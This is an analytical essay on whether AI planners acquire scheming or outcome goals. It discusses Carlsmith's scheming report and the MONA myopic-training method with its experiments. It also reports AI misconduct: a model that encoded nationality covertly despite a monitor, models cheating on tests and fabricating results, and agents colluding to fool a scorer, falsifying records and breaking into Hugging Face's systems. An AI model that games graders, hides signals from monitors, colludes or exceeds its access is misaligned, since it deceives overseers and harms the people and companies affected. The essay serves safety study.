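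Byrnes calls his charts oversimplified, and they are not based on measurements. Apart from his general argument, he relies on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier models did. Those reports support the claim that reasoning models are less trustworthy, but a model that cheats on a programming task would not necessarily betray its users later.

### Goals that end with the task

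The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. A schemer typically needs a beyond-episode goal, meaning a goal that concerns what happens after the episode ends. An episode is the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit, such as one microscope design from the request to the engineers' rating. If the planner looks for extra computing time to improve the current design, its goal falls within the episode. If it wants the microscope built, or wants computing time for designs nobody has requested yet, it has a beyond-episode goal.

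A planner whose goal ends with the rating may cheat to get a good rating, but it gains nothing by behaving well for a year to win people's trust. A planner with a longer-lasting goal might do that, and developers could then learn very little from its good behaviour in training. Training doesn't directly favour longer-lasting goals, because the reward for an episode doesn't depend on later events. But it also doesn't remove them if they don't lower the reward.

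Carlsmith also distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has something like a slot for a goal, and a separate engine of knowledge and means-end reasoning that pursues whatever is in the slot. In a messy system, goals, beliefs, skills and rules of thumb are tangled together and hard to separate. Carlsmith places people in between. They can work out how to do unfamiliar tasks, but they also rely on instincts suited to particular ones. A bond trader's instincts, for example, would mislead her if she traded cryptocurrency.

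In a clean system, where goals are separate from skills, developers could in principle make producing a good plan the goal without changing the system's abilities. But a small change in training could give the system a different goal, which it would pursue just as competently. A messy system would be harder to redirect, because its skills and values depend on each other. Carlsmith gives the example of two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work for its own sake, while Bob loves animals and wants the wages so that he can donate to animal charities. Even if they are equally clever and fit, Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion interferes with his work. A planner that worked on microscopes only as a step towards something else might have a similar handicap, and training would then favour planners that liked the work for its own sake.

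Unfortunately, the need to make novel plans favours clean goal-directedness, in which the reasoning is separable from the goal. Carlsmith argues that a narrow range of tasks rewards quick rules of thumb, while a wide range rewards explicit means-end reasoning. A planner that can design an instrument unlike any in its training probably has a good deal of general-purpose reasoning, which could also serve another goal.

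Planning well may require less goal-directedness than scheming does. AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, adapts flexibly enough to win, but it would have to be much more goal-directed to win as part of a long-term strategy for gaining power. Carlsmith suspects that the same may be true of more advanced work such as science. If he is right, a system could plan well without the goals or kind of mind that scheming requires, though training might still produce them.

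### Rewarding a step for its prospects

One way to confine a planner is to judge its reasoning instead of its results. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* describes grading each step as safer than grading only the final result, because it trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

Grading each step does not by itself make a planner short-sighted. In the version of GRPO with step grades, a step can still gain credit by setting up a later reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", removes that credit. Scientist AI is supposed to have no goals, whereas MONA is an attempt to make a motivated planner short-sighted.

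Ordinary RL trains an agent in situation s to choose the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

where r is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement, so that the agent maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here A is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing what the action leads to, of how much the action improves the prospects of the task. In a post about the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the foresight that ordinary RL produces "foresight-via-optimization" and the kind in MONA "foresight-via-reward". With MONA, the agent learns to prepare for the future only in ways that made sense to the overseer beforehand.

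A simple grid world shows the difference. An agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole in view of a camera. It gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box entering the hole. But the agent can also block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route takes 10 steps and the route that blocks the camera takes 25 (invented numbers), they earn 0.90 and 1.75 points. Ordinary RL credits the extra reward to the push that blocked the camera, so the agent learns to make that push.

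Under MONA, blocking the camera loses the agent 0.01 points and earns only the value the overseer assigns to it. An overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to value it. The method's main attraction is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise blocking the camera as cheating. In the experiment, the fully short-sighted agent delivered one box, while agents that took enough later rewards into account blocked the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, agents had to look somewhat further ahead to do the task well, but there was still a range in which they did it without cheating.

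Farquhar and colleagues also prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present situation, its immediate reward and its approval, but not later situations or rewards. The microscope planner would therefore have an incentive to make the engineers like its next proposal, but not to keep the same engineers grading it next month.

### Cheating that takes two steps

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, using two tasks in which a model could cheat by preparing in one step and benefiting in the next. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards in each task and differed only in whether rewards from the second step influenced training on the first.

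In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, even if they covered only easy cases, and another for a program that passed them. Ordinary RL taught it to write easy tests and poor programs, which scored well by its own tests but badly on tests that the researchers had kept back. MONA led to lower measured rewards but better programs. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that it had room to improve.)

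In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow did so 70% of the time. After ordinary RL, the model's decisions were almost perfect, although a monitor found hardly any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model was describing the same finances more sceptically for some nationalities than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

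The hidden signal came from the reward for good loan decisions, and the monitor had little effect on it, so the result is not good evidence that ordinary RL taught the model to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before RL began.

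The protection failed in another test, in which Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval for the summary. The trained model learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. The overseer's approval therefore has to depend on how good a step looks beforehand, not on what happens after it.

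These experiments are good evidence that cutting the link between steps removes one incentive to cheat. They are much weaker evidence about planners, because both language tasks had only two steps and neither required a new idea. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In some programming runs, the model wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A persuasive but misleading paragraph in the microscope plan would be the same kind of cheating. Farquhar and colleagues consider single-step cheating easier to detect and less dangerous if the steps are small enough.

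### What the confinement costs

MONA may rule out some of the most original plans. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to leading players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have great difficulty producing such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. They intended the method for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of 2025, which they thought people could still monitor.

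The laser plan might survive, though, because judging an idea is usually easier than having it. An engineer who had never considered a smaller laser could still see its merit once the planner explained it. In both language tasks, training with MONA also improved the models' real performance, which the researchers measured by held-out tests in one task and correct loan decisions in the other. One of the researchers, replying to a commenter, took this as a sign that a model can learn to do better than an overseer no more capable than itself. But the rewards also depended on facts, such as whether a program passed its tests, and not only on an overseer's opinion.

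An overseer can allow more original plans by consulting a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on whether a plan will succeed. But the overseer may then approve a plan because the bettors expect it to score well, even if it would do so by cheating. An overseer who waits for the real results and gives them to the system as feedback is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

Byrnes thinks the loss would be far greater for the powerful systems he expects. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, he discusses an earlier form of the same idea, which he learned from Karnofsky. He compares the AI to an employee who believes, every time she writes an e-mail, that the world will end just before she presses "send" and that her boss will then judge her on that e-mail alone. Even a lazy or selfish ordinary employee knows that someone will read the e-mail and that she will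 have to deal with the reply.

Suppose an AI that is designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier how its factory tempers steel. The question might be essential, but a boss who hasn't followed the design can't distinguish it from many similar questions that wouldn't help. Training based on her judgment would then reward questions for looking useful, even when they aren't. To judge them well, she might have to redo much of the project herself.

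Proposals to gather information are particularly hard to judge. If the AI asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard because it is unsure of the rules, the overseer doesn't know whether it is really unsure. An AI that is rewarded for sensible-looking requests has no reason to report its uncertainty honestly. This is a serious objection for novel planning, because Gwern's strongest argument for agents was that they can choose what to find out next. If the microscope planner couldn't get credit for asking about its own confusion, it would lose some of that advantage.

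Byrnes is probably right about an AI that learns everything from such feedback, but a language model starts with habits copied from people who were trying to finish their projects. Farquhar and colleagues note that short-sighted training can still produce coherent behaviour over longer periods, much as training on the next token produces coherent paragraphs. Byrnes warns that his criticism assumes brain-like RL and might not apply to language models, and he worries that there are good replies to it that he hasn't found. Comparing MONA with ordinary RL on a long design project would help to settle how much less capable MONA makes an AI.

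### Would the planner stay short-sighted?

Byrnes accepts that the scheme solves the narrow problem it is meant for. If an AI's feedback covers only what it did while thinking in a sealed computer, training cannot reinforce attempts to gain power outside. But one thinking step may last for hours, and training still rewards the AI for breaking problems into parts, inventing strategies and predicting the overseer's reaction within that step. The AI therefore develops the means-end reasoning it would need if it had a longer-lasting goal.

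Byrnes thinks the planner would probably want its plans to work, because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the one its developers intended. Overseers tend to approve plans they expect to work, so a planner with this goal would usually get high approval, and training would do little to change it. Suppose overseers approve 90% of the plans the planner expects to succeed and 10% of the others. A value function that rated only expected success would then predict approval correctly nine times out of ten. Byrnes adds that when several value functions fit the rewards equally well, the system tends to keep the one it finds first.

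A planner that wanted the microscope built would usually act the same as one that wanted approval. They would act differently if the director decided to shelve a good plan, or if a slightly worse-looking proposal would make it easier to build the microscope later. Training would correct the planner each time it gave up approval for a later result, but Byrnes worries that a capable planner might wait for an opportunity so large that the correction came too late.

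Karnofsky agreed that this could happen but considered it noticeably less likely than the more direct danger that training rewards a system for pursuing outcomes nobody intended. Byrnes largely shares his optimism about a system that learns almost entirely from human text, with a tiny amount of RL, but doubts that such a system could transform the world. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that their method comes with no guarantees. They worry that a planner might reason about its own goals and choose a step that commits its future self to them, and they connect this worry with Richard Ngo's criticism of short-sighted training.

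MONA therefore removes a reason to acquire outcome goals, but it doesn't remove outcome goals that happen to fit the training. Byrnes argues plausibly that such goals could exist, but he doesn't show how common they would be. Researchers could look for them by giving a MONA-trained planner many small chances to trade some approval for getting its design built.

### Models that cheat on their tests

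Tests of leading models and accidents provide evidence about how far the motive spreads in practice. METR used simple methods to read models' reasoning during its tests and catalogued cases of cheating. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) concludes that the models knew the cheating went against their users' intentions and did it anyway, so misunderstood instructions can't explain these cases. But knowingly cheating doesn't show that the models had a motive beyond scoring well, just as a student who knowingly copies an answer may want only the mark.

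In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. METR counted a model as cheating if it exploited faults in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. In some tasks, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

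The cheating was common enough to make METR's main measurement almost meaningless:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It also thinks that the wording of the task and surrounding prompts can affect how often models cheat. If so, much of the cheating may depend on how a model understands its task. A model with a lasting aim of its own would have less reason to change its behaviour when someone rephrased the instructions, though the wording could still affect whether it saw an opportunity.

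Other behaviour fits that interpretation less well. METR reports that the model concealed misbehaviour and that, in incidents OpenAI described, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A copy that will never receive the first copy's score has no obvious reason to help hide the evidence. But the two copies may have been working on the same job, and METR's summary is too brief to tell.

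METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was open. It reasoned that since OpenAI had noticed and reported this behaviour, OpenAI would probably also notice systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The inference that OpenAI would notice power-seeking is reasonable for a model that hides things badly, but the reported misbehaviour is much weaker evidence about a more skilful one. METR adds that outsiders can't check this with ordinary tests before a model's release, because they would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

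### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure hacking ability, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. According to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted, two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July.

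*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept the answers, and tried to alter the records of what they had done. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (noze) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. It also reports that METR reconstructed the motive as a wish to understand how the scorer worked.

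The agents had reason to be concerned with the scorer even though they could already obtain the answers. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Brief independent investigation*, readers pointed out that, under the task instructions, any agent that didn't use the intended method would fail. A published version of the scorer also penalised agents that had seen an answer by another route. The agents may have been wrong to think that OpenAI used this version, but it was a sensible guess. By one reader's account of the report, 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into as intended, so many agents had no honest way to succeed.

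This is the clearest real case of the spread that the approval-rate example describes. The agents had a task, worked out that their success depended on a grader, and put a great deal of effort into getting it to accept their answers. A grader's acceptance of an answer is also a state of the world, so in this report's terms the agents had an outcome goal, at least while they worked. Nobody had asked them to pursue that goal, and their pursuit of it extended beyond the test.

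### A task pursued too far, or aims of their own?

The agents may have pursued an assigned task much too far, or they may have had other aims that the test gave them a chance to pursue. Their effort to understand the scorer better favours the first explanation, since that understanding is of little use to a system that wants money, freedom or lasting influence. The LessWrong discussion quotes the investigators' finding that all or nearly all of the agents involved had started with ExploitGym tasks. If the agents had shared a general aim, others working on different tasks might have joined in, although some of those may never have seen the messages.

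The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed to try to avoid detection by people, and when they discussed altering records, they mostly wanted to fool the automatic scorer. An agent protecting a long-term aim would have worried about people first, because people can retrain it or switch it off. Some agents also refused to take part, including one that called the activity malicious. Another, which had helped with the attack, rejected a plan to deceive people. These differences make a shared hidden aim less likely, though they don't rule out different aims in different agents.

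The best evidence for aims beyond the task is that some agents took risks for others. Readers of the report describe agents recruiting others by arguing that hundreds of agents could benefit. An agent that cared only about its own result would not have responded to this argument. But the recruits reportedly had little left to lose, because they had nearly used up their budgets or believed the scorer would fail them whatever they did. They were also helping other agents pass the same kind of test. Their motive may have grown from "pass my task" to "help agents like me pass", which is broader than anything OpenAI assigned but far from a plan to gain power.

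All of this relies on inferring the agents' motives from records they sometimes falsified. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were not genuine. Readers also noted that the investigators couldn't question the model behind most of the activity, and that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 models to analyse the transcripts, even though one of those models had played a small part in the incident. The investigators found that these models tended to describe the agents' behaviour too kindly. The investigators also had to keep to an agreed list of questions, which did not include why the behaviour arose or what else the agents would have been willing to do.

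On balance, the task reading explains more of what happened, but a company whose systems are attacked is harmed either way. On this reading, a motive to do well on a task can produce harmful outcome goals even when no goal outlasts the task, so developers who prevented only lasting goals would not have prevented this behavior.

It is not yet known whether any motivation outlasted the task. One of the investigators said in the discussion that they had not looked at what agents did at the end of their runs, when Carlsmith's two kinds of goal would lead to different behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to study the motives behind serious incidents and how training produced them. Such a study could recreate the test in a sealed copy of the environment and tell some agents, halfway through, that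 the scorer had already accepted their answers. Agents that had only pursued the task too far should then stop working on the scorer. If any kept working on it, or turned to something else that nobody had assigned, that would be evidence that they had aims of their own.
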